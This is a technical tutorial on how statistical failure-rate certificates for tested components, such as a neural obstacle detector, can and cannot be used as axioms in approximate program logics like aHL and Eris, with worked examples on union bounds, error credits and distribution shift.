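# Using Statistical Certificates with Error ε and Confidence 1−δ inside Approximate Program Logics

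## Failure rate, confidence and Hoare triples

A statistical certificate uses tests on randomly drawn inputs to claim that a component's failure rate is at most ε. A second number, δ, bounds the probability that the testing procedure produces a false claim. An approximate program logic is a set of formal rules for proving properties of programs that behave randomly. A proof in such a logic gives an upper bound, β, on the probability that the program ends in a state that violates its specification. Engineers want to combine certificates with these proofs when a program they can verify by proof calls a component they can only test, as when a short control program relies on a neural network to read a camera image. This is difficult because ε and δ bound the probabilities of different events, while the logic provides only the single bound β.

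### The certificate

Let f be the component and P the operating distribution, meaning the probability distribution of the inputs that f will meet in use. The failure rate r(f) is the probability that f fails on an input drawn from P. Nobody knows r(f). A tester draws n independent inputs from P, runs f on them, counts the failures and computes an upper bound ε from the count. The procedure has confidence 1−δ if, whatever the true value of r(f),

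Pr over data [ r(f) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Computer scientists call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) proves it for a classifier and a fresh test set, provided whoever built the classifier committed to it before seeing the test examples. Then r(f) is a fixed number, and only ε varies inside the bracket from one draw of the data to the next.

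ε is a probability over future runs. If the certificate is true and ε = 0.001, then in the long run at most one input in a thousand leads to a failure. δ is a probability over repetitions of the testing procedure. If a great many teams each drew their own test data and each computed a bound for the same f, at most a fraction δ of those bounds would lie below r(f). Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, describe confidence in just these terms: whoever repeats the procedure many times must expect up to a fraction δ of the results to be wrong. In practice one team tests once. A million further kilometres of driving give the component many new inputs, but they do not give anyone a second set of test data from the same procedure.

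The same nesting of one probability inside another appears when the certificate covers a whole control loop. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) study a simulated car whose vision module estimates its position and whose controller acts on the estimate. They build a model from recorded runs, with a range for each transition probability. The ranges are wide enough that the model contains the true behaviour with probability at least 1−δ over the recordings. A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exhaustively, then finds the highest probability of an unsafe run within those ranges. This is their ε, though they use other letters.

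### The failure-free test

In the running example, the component f is an obstacle detector, a neural network that takes a camera image and reports whether something is in the vehicle's path. A braking program calls f K = 10 times per run, each time on a different image. Each image follows the distribution P, but successive images of the same road are unlikely to be independent. The program brakes correctly if all ten answers are right. The team building it wants a certificate with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01.

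The simplest procedure is to draw n images, run the detector on all of them, and issue the certificate only if it makes no mistake. A detector with failure rate r(f) gets through n independent tests with probability (1 − r(f))^n. If r(f) is above ε, this is less than (1−ε)^n. So a bad detector earns a certificate with probability at most (1−ε)^n, and the team needs an n for which

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, that is, n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

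For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 the quotient is 4,602.9, so 4,603 tests without a failure are enough. If any test fails, the team issues no certificate, which is equivalent to issuing the trivial bound ε = 1. That bound is always true, so the PAC inequality holds whether the detector is good or bad.

Since (1−ε)^n is at most e^(−εn), n = ln(1/δ)/ε tests are always enough. Reducing ε by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as many tests, while reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number, to 9,206.

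The value δ = 0.01 is a worst case, which only detectors just above the limit approach:

| True failure rate r(f) | Chance of passing 4,603 tests | The certificate r(f) ≤ 0.001 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 63% | true |
| 0.0005 | 10% | true |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | true |
| 0.002 | 0.01% | false |

The test also often rejects good components. A detector twice as reliable as the target still fails nine times in ten. The table does not give the share of issued certificates that are false, because that share depends on which detectors people test.

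Failure-free testing is older than machine learning. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which applies it to components like the detector, says it is usually used in mechanical and electrical engineering. The best-known software case comes from nuclear regulation. The Sizewell B power station has a computer-based protection system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that this system went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001. By the formula above, 5,000 failure-free tests support that claim with 99.3% confidence. A bound of 0.0001 at 99% confidence would take 46,050 tests, which is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 given in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests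 in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025) uses the same formula to bound the share of inputs on which an automaton extracted from a neural network may be unstable without the samples revealing it.

All of this depends on assumptions that the test cannot check. Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions of IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety: the test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in operation, the test runs must be independent, and the testers must recognise every failure. Recognising failures is easy for a reactor, since every simulated emergency ought to cause a shutdown, but for camera images somebody has to label thousands of pictures correctly.

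The assumption about the input distribution can cause the largest error if it is wrong. In a worked example by Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes of input give a bound on the failure rate of about 0.001 at 95% confidence. One class gets only six tests because the testers expect it to make up 0.2% of operation. If its real share is 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.04. For the detector, foggy nights could be a class that gets few tests but is more common in operation than the testers expect.

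### Clopper–Pearson and the intervals that fall short

A tester who sees failures can still compute a bound, and the standard method is the Clopper–Pearson interval of 1934. Its one-sided upper bound after k failures in n tests is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability at least δ. The failure-free test is the special case k = 0, where the bound ε solves (1−ε)^n = δ. One failure among the 4,603 images would raise the 99% bound from 0.001 to about 0.00144. The two-sided interval allows error probability δ/2 at each end, so its upper end after a failure-free test on these images is 0.00115.

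Statisticians often call the method "exact". In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) call the name slightly misleading, because for many true values the interval is right more often than its nominal confidence, which is a safe error. Simpler bounds are also safe but can need much more data to give the same guarantee. For the same 4,603 tests without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its mean, only bounds the failure rate by 0.022, which is about twenty times weaker than the exact method's bound.

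Errors in the unsafe direction are common in statistical model checking, which estimates a probability or an average by simulating many random runs of a system model. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) defines soundness in terms of coverage probability, the long-run fraction of confidence intervals that contain the true value when the whole procedure is repeated. A procedure is sound if its coverage probability is at least the nominal confidence 1−δ and its intervals stay within the stated width. For failure probabilities, the paper requires this at every possible true value, not just on average over all values. The upper end of a sound interval can serve as the ε of a certificate.

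Several textbook methods reach their nominal confidence only on average. Budde and colleagues name the Wald, Wilson score, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals. The Wald interval, which is the observed share of failures plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, can fall far short of its nominal confidence when failures are rare. If no test fails, it shrinks to the single point 0, a defect that Langford had already criticised. A detector with r(f) = 0.0001 passes all 4,603 tests 63% of the time, and each time the Wald interval excludes the true value. A nominal 99% Wald interval therefore has an actual confidence of at most 37% in this case.

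Meggendorfer and colleagues counted the Wilson interval with a continuity correction as sound. Budde and colleagues, including all three members of the earlier team, reclassified it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when the true probability is near 0 or 1, as is usually the case for a safety certificate.

Stopping rules can also make an interval unsound. In the scheme of Chow and Robbins, the tester recomputes the interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. This favours samples that happen to look precise early, so even Clopper–Pearson becomes unsound when used this way.

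Budde and colleagues measured the shortfall on realistic models by repeating the procedure 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmark problems, at a nominal confidence of 0.95. They estimated expected rewards, which are averages of a cost or gain accumulated over a run, so the figures do not carry over directly to failure probabilities.

| Method | Lowest coverage | Average coverage | Problems with a statistically significant shortfall |
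|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 0.908 | 0.946 | 10 of 44 |
| Student's t interval | 0.902 | 0.947 | 9 of 44 |
| Chow–Robbins stopping | 0.723 | 0.937 | 16 of 44 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality | 0.999 | 1.000 | none |

In its worst case, the Chow–Robbins scheme gave a wrong interval 28% of the time when the user had accepted 5%, although the averages look harmless. On a small model built to expose the problem, the normal interval covered the true value in only about 39% of repetitions. Nearly all the expected reward in that model came from an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, and the probability that this outcome never occurs in 500 runs is 0.999^500, about 61%.

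Users who rely on default settings may never notice that a tool's statistical method is unsound. Of the tools that Budde and colleagues surveyed, five of eight used a sound method for probabilities when the number of runs was fixed in advance, and two of ten did so when the user fixed the precision instead. For probabilities, they recommend Clopper–Pearson, which needs at most 9,701 runs for an interval of ±0.01 at 95% confidence. The Okamoto bound, the form of Hoeffding's inequality that most of the sound tools use, needs 18,445. If the method behind a certificate is unsound, the real chance of a false certificate can exceed the stated δ, in which case every later calculation with δ uses too small a value.

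### Hoare triples with a failure probability

Program logics start from a non-probabilistic statement, the Hoare triple, which Hoare introduced in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Textbooks now write it as {Φ} c {Ψ}. It means that if the precondition Φ holds before the program c starts, then the postcondition Ψ holds when c ends.

Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. Its postcondition is that the remainder is smaller than y and that x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient. The triple covers only runs that terminate, so it needs no precondition, even though the program runs forever when y is 0. Hoare stated this restriction and left termination to a separate argument.

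A single bad run is enough to refute an ordinary triple. "After the call, the detector's answer is right" is therefore useless as a postcondition for any detector that sometimes errs. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, repair this by attaching a number to the triple. Their judgment

⊢β c : Φ ⇒ Ψ

means that from any state satisfying Φ, the postcondition Ψ fails with probability at most β. Formally, the judgment is valid if, for every memory m that satisfies Φ,

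Pr over runs of c from m [ not Ψ ] ≤ β,

where a memory is one assignment of values to the program's variables.

The formulas Φ and Ψ contain no probabilities. Each is true or false of a single memory, as in Hoare's logic, and only the index β expresses uncertainty. The bound must hold for every permitted starting memory, and the probability comes from the random choices that c makes after it starts. Under the definition, a run that never ends does not count as a failure, so for a braking program somebody must rule out such runs separately.

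If a program picks a whole number x from 1 to 1,000 uniformly at random, and the postcondition is that x is not 1, then the judgment is valid exactly when β is at least 0.001. This follows from the program's definition, without any experiment.

Let c be the program that draws one image from P and runs the detector on it, and let Ψ be the formula "the answer is right". The probability that Ψ fails is r(f), so the judgment is valid exactly when r(f) ≤ β. Like ε, β is a probability over runs. The judgment doesn't refer to the test data or contain anything that corresponds to δ. The logic's proof rules then combine judgments about the ten separate calls into one about the whole braking program.

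A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, commonly has to show that the system's failure rate is below a single threshold. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for manipulation robots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) includes a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification among its accepted forms of guarantee. Engineers who divide such a threshold among the parts of a system need one number from each part to compare with its share, but the detector's certificate gives them two, the error ε and the confidence 1−δ.

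## How approximate program logics add up error

A proof in an approximate program logic starts from the program's random draws. It bounds the probability that each draw goes wrong and combines these bounds into one index β for the whole program. In aHL, the logic in which Barthe and colleagues introduced the judgment ⊢β c : Φ ⇒ Ψ, the bounds combine by the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities,

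Pr[A or B] ≤ Pr[A] + Pr[B].

The inequality holds whether or not the events are independent. Eris, a logic from 2024, can also average over the outcomes of a draw, which sometimes gives a much smaller β.

### The rules of aHL

| Rule | What it allows | Resulting index |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | After a random draw, assume a formula that fails with probability at most β | β |
| Sequence | Join c₁, which leads from Φ to Θ with index β₁, and c₂, which leads from Θ to Ψ with index β₂ | β₁ + β₂ |
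| Conjunction | Claim two postconditions of the same program at once | β₁ + β₂ |
| Conditional | Conclude Ψ after an if-statement when both branches reach Ψ with index β | β |
| Case split | Join proofs from two different preconditions | the larger of the two |
| Frame | Keep a formula about variables that the program does not change | 0 |
| Loop | Repeat a body that preserves a formula with index β, for at most k rounds | k·β |
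| Weakening | Replace the index by a larger one | any larger number |

The sequence rule adds β₁ and β₂ because a run of c₁ followed by c₂ can fail in two ways. Either c₁ ends in a memory that violates Θ, which has probability at most β₁, or c₁ ends in a memory that satisfies Θ and c₂ then ends in one that violates Ψ. The judgment for c₂ bounds the probability of this second failure by β₂ for every memory that satisfies Θ.

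The sampling rule needs an axiom for each distribution, which someone has to prove outside the logic using ordinary mathematics. Barthe and colleagues work mostly with Laplace noise, a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak. If its scale parameter is s, a sample lies within (1/s)·ln(1/β) of the mean except with probability β. The person writing the proof chooses β. With s = 1, the distance is 4.6 for β = 0.01 and 6.9 for β = 0.001.

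A three-line program shows the rules at work:

1. Draw x uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000.
2. Draw y uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 500.
3. Set z to (x − 1)·(y − 1).

The postcondition is that z is not 0. For line 1, the sampling rule gives "x is not 1" with index 0.001. For line 2, it gives "y is not 1" with index 0.002. Line 2 does not change x, so the frame rule preserves "x is not 1" without increasing the index, and the conjunction rule joins the two formulas. Line 3 does no sampling, so ordinary Hoare logic proves it with index 0. The sequence rule adds the three indices to give β = 0.003. The exact failure probability is 1 − 0.999 × 0.998 = 0.002998. The difference of 0.000002 is the probability that x and y are both 1, which the union bound counts twice.

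Barthe and colleagues also show how to turn an aHL proof into an ordinary Hoare proof. They replace each random draw with an abstract procedure that always returns a good value and adds the draw's failure probability to an extra variable. In the example, this variable starts at 0 and rises to 0.001, then to 0.003. The Hoare proof shows that z is not 0 and that the extra variable ends at no more than 0.003.

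Suppose the team knew that r(f) is at most 0.001 for the braking program, which calls the detector ten times. If the program drew each image independently from P, the loop rule would give an error bound of 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. But successive images of one road depend on each other. After a foggy image, the next is probably foggy too, and the detector may fail on it far more often than once in a thousand. The judgment for a single call must also hold when the call starts from the memory left by a foggy image, so an index of 0.001 could be too small.

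The team can avoid this by modelling the ten images as one draw from their joint distribution. Each answer on its own is still wrong with probability at most 0.001. The conjunction rule adds the ten bounds and again gives 0.01, however strongly the images depend on each other.

Barthe and colleagues developed aHL on algorithms that add noise to protect private data, and proved how accurate the noisy answers remain. One of these algorithms, Report-noisy-max, adds Laplace noise to each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest noisy score. To reach a total index β with m candidates, the proof allots each candidate a failure probability of β/m. The winner's true score then falls short of the best by less than (4/s)·ln(m/β), where s is now the algorithm's privacy parameter. For s = 1 and β = 0.01, this bound is 27.6 with ten candidates and 46.1 with a thousand. Having a hundred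 times as many candidates less than doubles the bound, so the union bound adds little to the error here.

In another example, the Sparse Vector algorithm, an outside party sees each answer before choosing the next query. The sum remains valid because the judgment for each step covers every memory that satisfies its precondition, whatever query that memory contains.

### What a single fixed index loses

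aHL's formulas describe single memories, so they cannot express properties of a distribution over memories, such as "x is uniformly distributed" or "x and y are independent". Barthe and colleagues therefore note that their logic does not support reasoning from independence. *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) adds concentration inequalities, which bound how far a sum of many random quantities strays from its mean.

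A union bound can greatly overstate the probability of failure when a system tolerates some errors. Suppose the braking program uses ten answers, each wrong with probability 0.001, and still works if up to two are wrong. A union bound proof can require eight particular answers to be right, which gives β = 0.008. If the errors were independent, the probability of three or more would be about 0.00000012.

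Bounds for branching programs lose precision for a different reason, because the proof does not weight each branch by its probability. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi, 2018) automates proofs in the style of aHL and gives a small example. A program flips a fair coin, then fails with probability p after heads and p/2 after tails. Weighting each branch by 1/2 gives the true failure probability, 0.75p. Adding the bounds for the two paths would give 1.5p, but since only one path can happen in a run, the proof may take the larger bound, p, instead.

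The index is also a constant. It may contain fixed parameters, such as the number of candidates m, but it cannot refer to a value the program computes as it runs. If a program draws a number n between 0 and 10 and then calls the detector n times, an aHL proof has to allow for ten calls in every run.

### Error credits

Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024), in *Error Credits*, remove this restriction by moving the failure probability out of the judgment and into the formulas. Their logic, Eris, is a separation logic, a kind of Hoare logic whose formulas can stand for resources. The formula A ∗ B means that a proof owns A and B separately, and a proof cannot in general copy what it owns. Separation logics usually treat pieces of computer memory this way. Eris adds the error credit ↯(β), a permission to fail with probability β. The triple

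{P ∗ ↯(β)} e {Q}

means that if P holds at the start, the program e crashes or returns a result that violates Q with probability at most β.

A proof can split ↯(β₁ + β₂) into ↯(β₁) ∗ ↯(β₂), join the parts again, or discard credits. From ↯(1) it can derive False, which closes the current case. This step is sound because every failure probability is at most 1, so an error bound of 1 always holds.

The sampling rule determines how credits reach the cases that need them. When a program draws n uniformly from 0 to N, the proof may assign a different amount F(n) to each outcome, provided that the average does not exceed what it had before the draw:

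( F(0) + F(1) + … + F(N) ) / (N + 1) ≤ β.

Aguirre and colleagues call this expectation-preserving composition. It follows from elementary probability, since a program's failure probability is the average of its failure probabilities after each outcome of the draw. To exclude a single bad value, the proof assigns 1 to that value and 0 to the others, which adds 1/(N+1) to the error bound. In this special case the rule has the same effect as aHL's sampling rule. Eris also yields a sequence rule that adds the error bounds of the steps, as in aHL.

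*Modular Reasoning about Error Bounds for Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (Li, Aguirre et al., 2025) illustrates the method with a program that draws two integers, each uniformly from 0 to 3, and returns their sum. The postcondition is that the sum is greater than 0, which fails only when both integers are 0, with probability 1/16.

The smallest index provable with aHL's rules is 1/4. The proof needs a formula about a that holds between the two draws. If this formula excludes a = 0, the draw of a adds 1/4 to the index. If it permits a = 0, the judgment for the draw of b must hold from a memory where a = 0, and the program fails from there with probability 1/4.

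In Eris, the proof starts with ↯(1/16) and proceeds as follows:

| Step | Outcome | Credits after the step | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a | a is 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | nothing, as the sum is already positive |
| Draw a | a is 0 | 1/4 | that b is not 0 |
| Draw b, after a = 0 | b is 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | nothing, as the sum is positive |
| Draw b, after a = 0 | b is 0 | 1 | nothing, as ↯(1) gives False |

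The averages satisfy the sampling rule at both draws, since (1/4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/16 at the first and (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4 at the second. The proof therefore gives the exact failure probability, 1/16, which is a quarter of aHL's bound. It doesn't need a formula for the independence of a and b, because the program draws b the same way whatever the value of a, and the rule is valid for each value of a separately.

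The number of credits can also depend on computed values. Aguirre and colleagues apply a function that may fail to every element of a list of random length. In the detector version of this example, the program draws n uniformly from 0 to 10 and then makes n calls that each use 0.001 credits. The proof assigns 0.001·n credits to each outcome n, which averages to 0.005. aHL would need 0.01, the amount for n = 10.

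A proof can also store credits for later. Aguirre and colleagues consider an array that grows on demand, on a computer where each memory write has a small probability of failing. When an array of N elements is full, the next insertion first copies all N to a larger block, so that insertion is far more likely to fail than the others. As in the textbook analysis of such an array's running time, it is enough if each insertion supplies credits for three writes. One write's worth covers the insertion itself, and the rest is saved for the next copy. A programmer can then treat every insertion as having the same failure probability, without knowing when the copying happens.

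If {↯(β)} e {Q} has a proof, then the probability that e terminates with a result that violates Q is at most β, however the proof moves its credits around. Like aHL, Eris does not count a run that never ends as a failure. Aguirre and colleagues give an example that returns a right answer with probability 5/8, returns a wrong one with probability 1/4, and runs forever with probability 1/8. A credit of 1/4 is enough to verify it in Eris. They also define a total-correctness version of the logic, which counts running forever as a failure and so requires a credit of 3/8 for the same program. With this version, the braking program would not need a separate argument about endless runs.

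### Related logics and successors

*Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2021) extends aHL to programs that take other programs as arguments. Its higher-order union bound logic mostly treats the index as aHL does, but adds a rule for unknown code. If a component breaks some condition with probability at most β per call, then any code that calls it at most k times, and has no direct access to its private data, breaks the condition with probability at most k·β. For the detector, this rule would give the bound for K = 10 calls without using the braking program's code, provided that each call takes a fresh image from P. The proviso is needed because code that could choose the images itself could choose ones that the detector gets wrong.

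*An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2018) presents Ellora, a logic whose formulas describe distributions over memories. They can express that two variables are independent or that an expected value has a certain size. Whenever ⊢β c : Φ ⇒ Ψ is derivable in aHL, one can prove in Ellora that running c from a distribution in which Φ always holds gives one where Pr[not Ψ] ≤ β. The bound β is then part of an ordinary postcondition, which can also include other statements about probabilities. Ellora proofs can use concentration bounds, but whoever writes the proof has to reason about distributions throughout.

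Later work on Eris keeps the single-memory approach. Li and colleagues (2025) introduce Coneris, which covers concurrent programs. A Coneris triple must hold for every possible interleaving of the threads. When two threads each add a random number from 0 to 3 to a shared counter, the probability of a final 0 is still 1/16. Splitting the 1/16 credit evenly between the threads does not work, because a thread can turn 1/32 into at most 1/8 for the outcome 0, and two such amounts make 1/4, less than the full credit that the proof needs. The Coneris proof instead keeps the credits in a shared store, where the thread that draws first can use all of them and leave the result for the other. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) extends Eris to programs that generate samples from continuous distributions.

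Elton (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of formulas about single memories. Suppose a program draws a secret number uniformly from N+1 possibilities, and unknown code that cannot see the secret guesses it. The guess is right with probability at most 1/(N+1). If the program asks for the guess before it draws the secret, this bound is easy to prove in Eris by spending 1/(N+1) credits to exclude the guessed value from the draw. If the program draws the secret first, the proof would have to exclude a value that the unknown code has not yet guessed. Li and colleagues know of no proof for this case that uses only the standard rules of Eris. After the draw, a formula in Eris can say which value the secret has, but not that all values remain equally likely. Elton therefore delays the draw in the formal model until the program needs the value, and adds a resource that records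 the distribution in the meantime. Li and colleagues prove that the delay does not change the program's behaviour.

For programs without unknown code, the rules of such logics are in principle strong enough to prove every true statement of the relevant kind. Hostert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness of Iris-Based Program Logics*, prove this property, called completeness, for several logics built on the same framework as Eris, including one with error credits, though some of the logics needed one or two extra rules first. Li and colleagues note that an earlier completeness proof for Eris, by Liu, applies only to closed programs, which contain no unknown parts. Liu's proof does not cover a program that draws its images from P, because nobody can write P down as code.

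### The same letters for different numbers

These papers use different letters for the index, and some of their letters also appear in certificates with another meaning.

| Context | Letter for the index β | Other meanings of ε and δ |
|---|---|---|
| aHL and Ellora | β | ε sets the width of Laplace noise |
| Higher-order union bound logic | δ | |
| Eris, Coneris and Elton | ε | |
| Statistical certificates | none | ε bounds the failure rate, δ bounds the chance of a false certificate |
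| Differential privacy | none | ε is the privacy budget, δ an allowance for extra privacy loss |

Differential privacy deserves particular care, since many examples for aHL come from that field. It requires that the output of a program reveal little about any one person's data. For two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's entry, and for any set S of outputs, an (ε, δ)-private program satisfies

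Pr[output on D is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output on D′ is in S] + δ.

*Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (2025) describes this δ as accounting for the probability of privacy loss. Unlike β or a certificate's δ, this δ is part of a comparison between two runs on different data. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) uses a relational logic, which compares two runs, for privacy and a separate logic, aHL, with its index β, for accuracy.

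Eris has the most misleading notation for anyone who wants to use a certificate in a proof. The credit appears in its papers as ↯(ε), which looks like the place for a certificate's ε, and the triple has no second parameter to show that δ is missing.

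## Why a statistical certificate is not an axiom of the logic

aHL's sampling rule rests on axioms from outside the logic, and the detector's certificate, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, looks like a way to get one. The team would give each call to the detector the index 0.001, with the postcondition "the answer is right", and the loop rule would give 0.01 for ten calls. This can go wrong in four ways. The certificate may be false. It averages over inputs, whereas a judgment covers every starting memory. The program may show the detector other inputs than the test did. And ε may depend on the test data, although an index is a constant.

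### The order of the quantifiers

Let c again be the program that draws an image from P and runs the detector on it. The judgment with index 0.001 means:

for every starting memory m: Pr over runs of c from m [ the answer is wrong ] ≤ 0.001.

The certificate rests on a different statement:

for every P and every f fixed before the test: Pr over data [ Pr over x from P [ f is wrong on x ] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

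With ε = 0.001, the condition inside the outer brackets is equivalent to the judgment, which is true or false of a particular detector. The certificate adds an outer probability over the test data. The PAC statement therefore describes a procedure that certifies a false judgment with probability at most δ over the draw of the test data.

In *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*, Bastani (2021) separates the correctness of a program from confidence in the tool that produced it. The tool, StatCoder, sets thresholds in programs that use neural networks, such as how confident a network must be before the program reports a person. A finished program is "approximately correct" if every such component meets its stated failure rate. δ appears only in the requirement on StatCoder, which must produce an approximately correct program with probability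 at least 1−δ over the draw of its examples.

To serve as a rule of the logic, the test would have to guarantee r(f) ≤ 0.001 for every detector that passes. But a detector with r(f) = 0.002 passes 4,603 tests with probability 0.01%, and one such detector is enough to make the rule unsound. Barthe and colleagues prove that every derivable judgment is valid if the axioms are valid. For such a detector, the team would derive an error bound of 0.01 for ten calls when the true probability of a wrong answer can be as high as 0.02, and no step of the proof would look wrong. The axiom for Laplace noise does not have this problem, because it is a theorem about a known formula.

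### Every starting memory

Suppose now that the team knows that r(f) is exactly 0.0005. Even then, 0.001 is not a valid index for the bare call a ← f(x), where x already holds an image. The judgment must hold from every memory, including those in which x holds an image that the detector gets wrong. A trained network normally gives the same answer for the same image, so from such a memory the call fails with probability 1. The smallest valid index is therefore 1 if the detector errs on any image, and 0 if it never errs.

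The failure rate comes from the draw of the image, so the program must include this draw as a command: x ← P; a ← f(x). The draw overwrites any earlier value of x, so the program fails with probability r(f) from every starting memory.

Nobody knows P, so nobody can prove an axiom for it in particular. But distributions in aHL can take parameters. The team can add a variable w that stands for the unknown operating distribution and never changes, and write P_w for the distribution and r_w(f) for the detector's failure rate under it. The judgment becomes

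⊢0.001 x ← P_w; a ← f(x) : r_w(f) ≤ 0.001 ⇒ the answer is right.

The precondition is a mathematical statement about the value of w, so it is true or false of each memory, as aHL requires, even though its definition involves a probability. The sampling rule then proves the judgment for all distributions. A digital camera can produce only finitely many different images, so these distributions are discrete, as aHL also requires.

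This proof shows with certainty that if the failure rate is at most 0.001, the index is valid. The team can finish it before testing anything, and they need the certificate only to support the claim that the failure rate is that low.

### Inputs that the program brings about

The repaired judgment describes a program that draws its image from P, but in a real vehicle the program's earlier decisions affect which image the camera captures next.

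Suppose the test images come from recordings of human drivers. Only 0.1% are close-ups, less than two metres from an obstacle, because people rarely drive that close. The detector is wrong on half of the close-ups and right on everything else, so r(f) = 0.0005 and the certificate is true. A parking program calls the detector once and, if it reports an obstacle, creeps forward to within two metres and calls it again before deciding whether to stop. The second image is always a close-up, so the second answer is wrong half the time. A proof that used the certificate's bound of 0.001 for each call would give a bound of 0.002 on the probability that at least one call is wrong.

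In the Sparse Vector algorithm, an outside party could choose the queries without harm because the program adds fresh noise after receiving each query, and the axiom for the noise holds for any query. The detector adds no randomness. Its failure rate comes entirely from the choice of image, so code that influences the image also influences the rate.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, observed this problem in a walking robot that avoids chairs using boxes drawn around them by a pre-trained network. They enlarged the boxes by a fixed margin, chosen on calibration data to keep the rate of missed obstacles below ε. One version of the margin bounded the miss rate on average over rooms and robot positions. In 100 simulated test rooms, the miss rate with this version exceeded ε at every value of ε they tried. In 30 real rooms with ε = 0.15, the system missed obstacles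 in every trial with this version, and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials.

Part of this excess arises instead because Dixit and colleagues counted a trial as a miss if the detector erred on any of the trial's many images. But collisions under the averaged margin also became more frequent as they moved the robot's positions further from those in the calibration data.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example showing that the failure can be total. An object starts at a random height between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The engineers' model has the direction of control backwards, so a command to push the object up pushes it down. The controller used for calibration always commands a downward push, so the object rises and every run is safe. From these runs the engineers compute a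 margin that covers the model's error in, say, 90% of runs. They build this margin into a new controller, which commands an upward push to allow for the error. For suitable settings, every run of the new controller ends below 0 with a model error larger than the margin. The margin is the exact 90% value, so more calibration data would not have helped.

### The κε bound

The team can still use the certificate if it can limit how far the inputs differ from P. Let Q be the distribution of the image at a particular call, given the memory just before that call. Suppose there is a number κ such that

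Q(A) ≤ κ · P(A) for every set A of images.

Now let A be the set of images that the detector gets wrong. Then P(A) is the failure rate r(f), and Q(A) is the probability that this call fails, so

Q(A) ≤ κ · r(f) ≤ κε.

The call therefore has the valid index κε whenever the certificate is true. In the parking example, if the second image is a random close-up from P, close-ups are 1,000 times as common as under P, so κ = 1,000 and the exact failure probability is κ · r(f) = 0.5. The team knows only that r(f) ≤ 0.001, so its bound is 1,000 · 0.001 = 1, which is valid but useless because no probability exceeds 1.

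Bishop and Povyakalo's example, in which a misjudged input class has a share of 10.2% instead of 0.2%, gives another check on the κε bound. If the distribution of inputs within each class is unchanged, κ is 51 and the bound is 0.051, not far above the 0.04 they calculated from the test results for each class.

This condition also appears in research on online learning, where a learner makes predictions one at a time while an adversary influences the inputs. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) calls such inputs σ-smooth, where σ is 1/κ, and lets the adversary choose each distribution after seeing the earlier inputs and predictions. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) states the bound for each input's distribution conditional on everything that came before. aHL's loop rule needs this conditional bound because the judgment for a call must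 hold from every memory that earlier calls can produce.

Suppose 1% of the images under P are foggy, but a foggy image is followed by another with probability 0.9. Each of the ten images still follows P, but from a memory left by a foggy image, κ is at least 0.9/0.01 = 90. The single joint draw of all ten images avoids this factor, but only if the detector's answers don't influence the later images. If they do, and κ is 5 at every call, the loop rule gives an error bound of 10 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.05. To get back to 0.01, the team would need ε = 0.0002, which takes 23,024 failure-free tests instead of 4,603.

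No finite κ exists if the program can bring about a kind of image that never occurs under P. If such images are rare in operation, a weaker condition from *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) may still help. It requires only that every event with probability at most ε under P has probability at most some number η at the call. If the certificate is true, the failure set is such an event, so η is a valid index. Somebody has to justify κ or η from knowledge of the program and its surroundings, because test images from P alone contain no information about Q.

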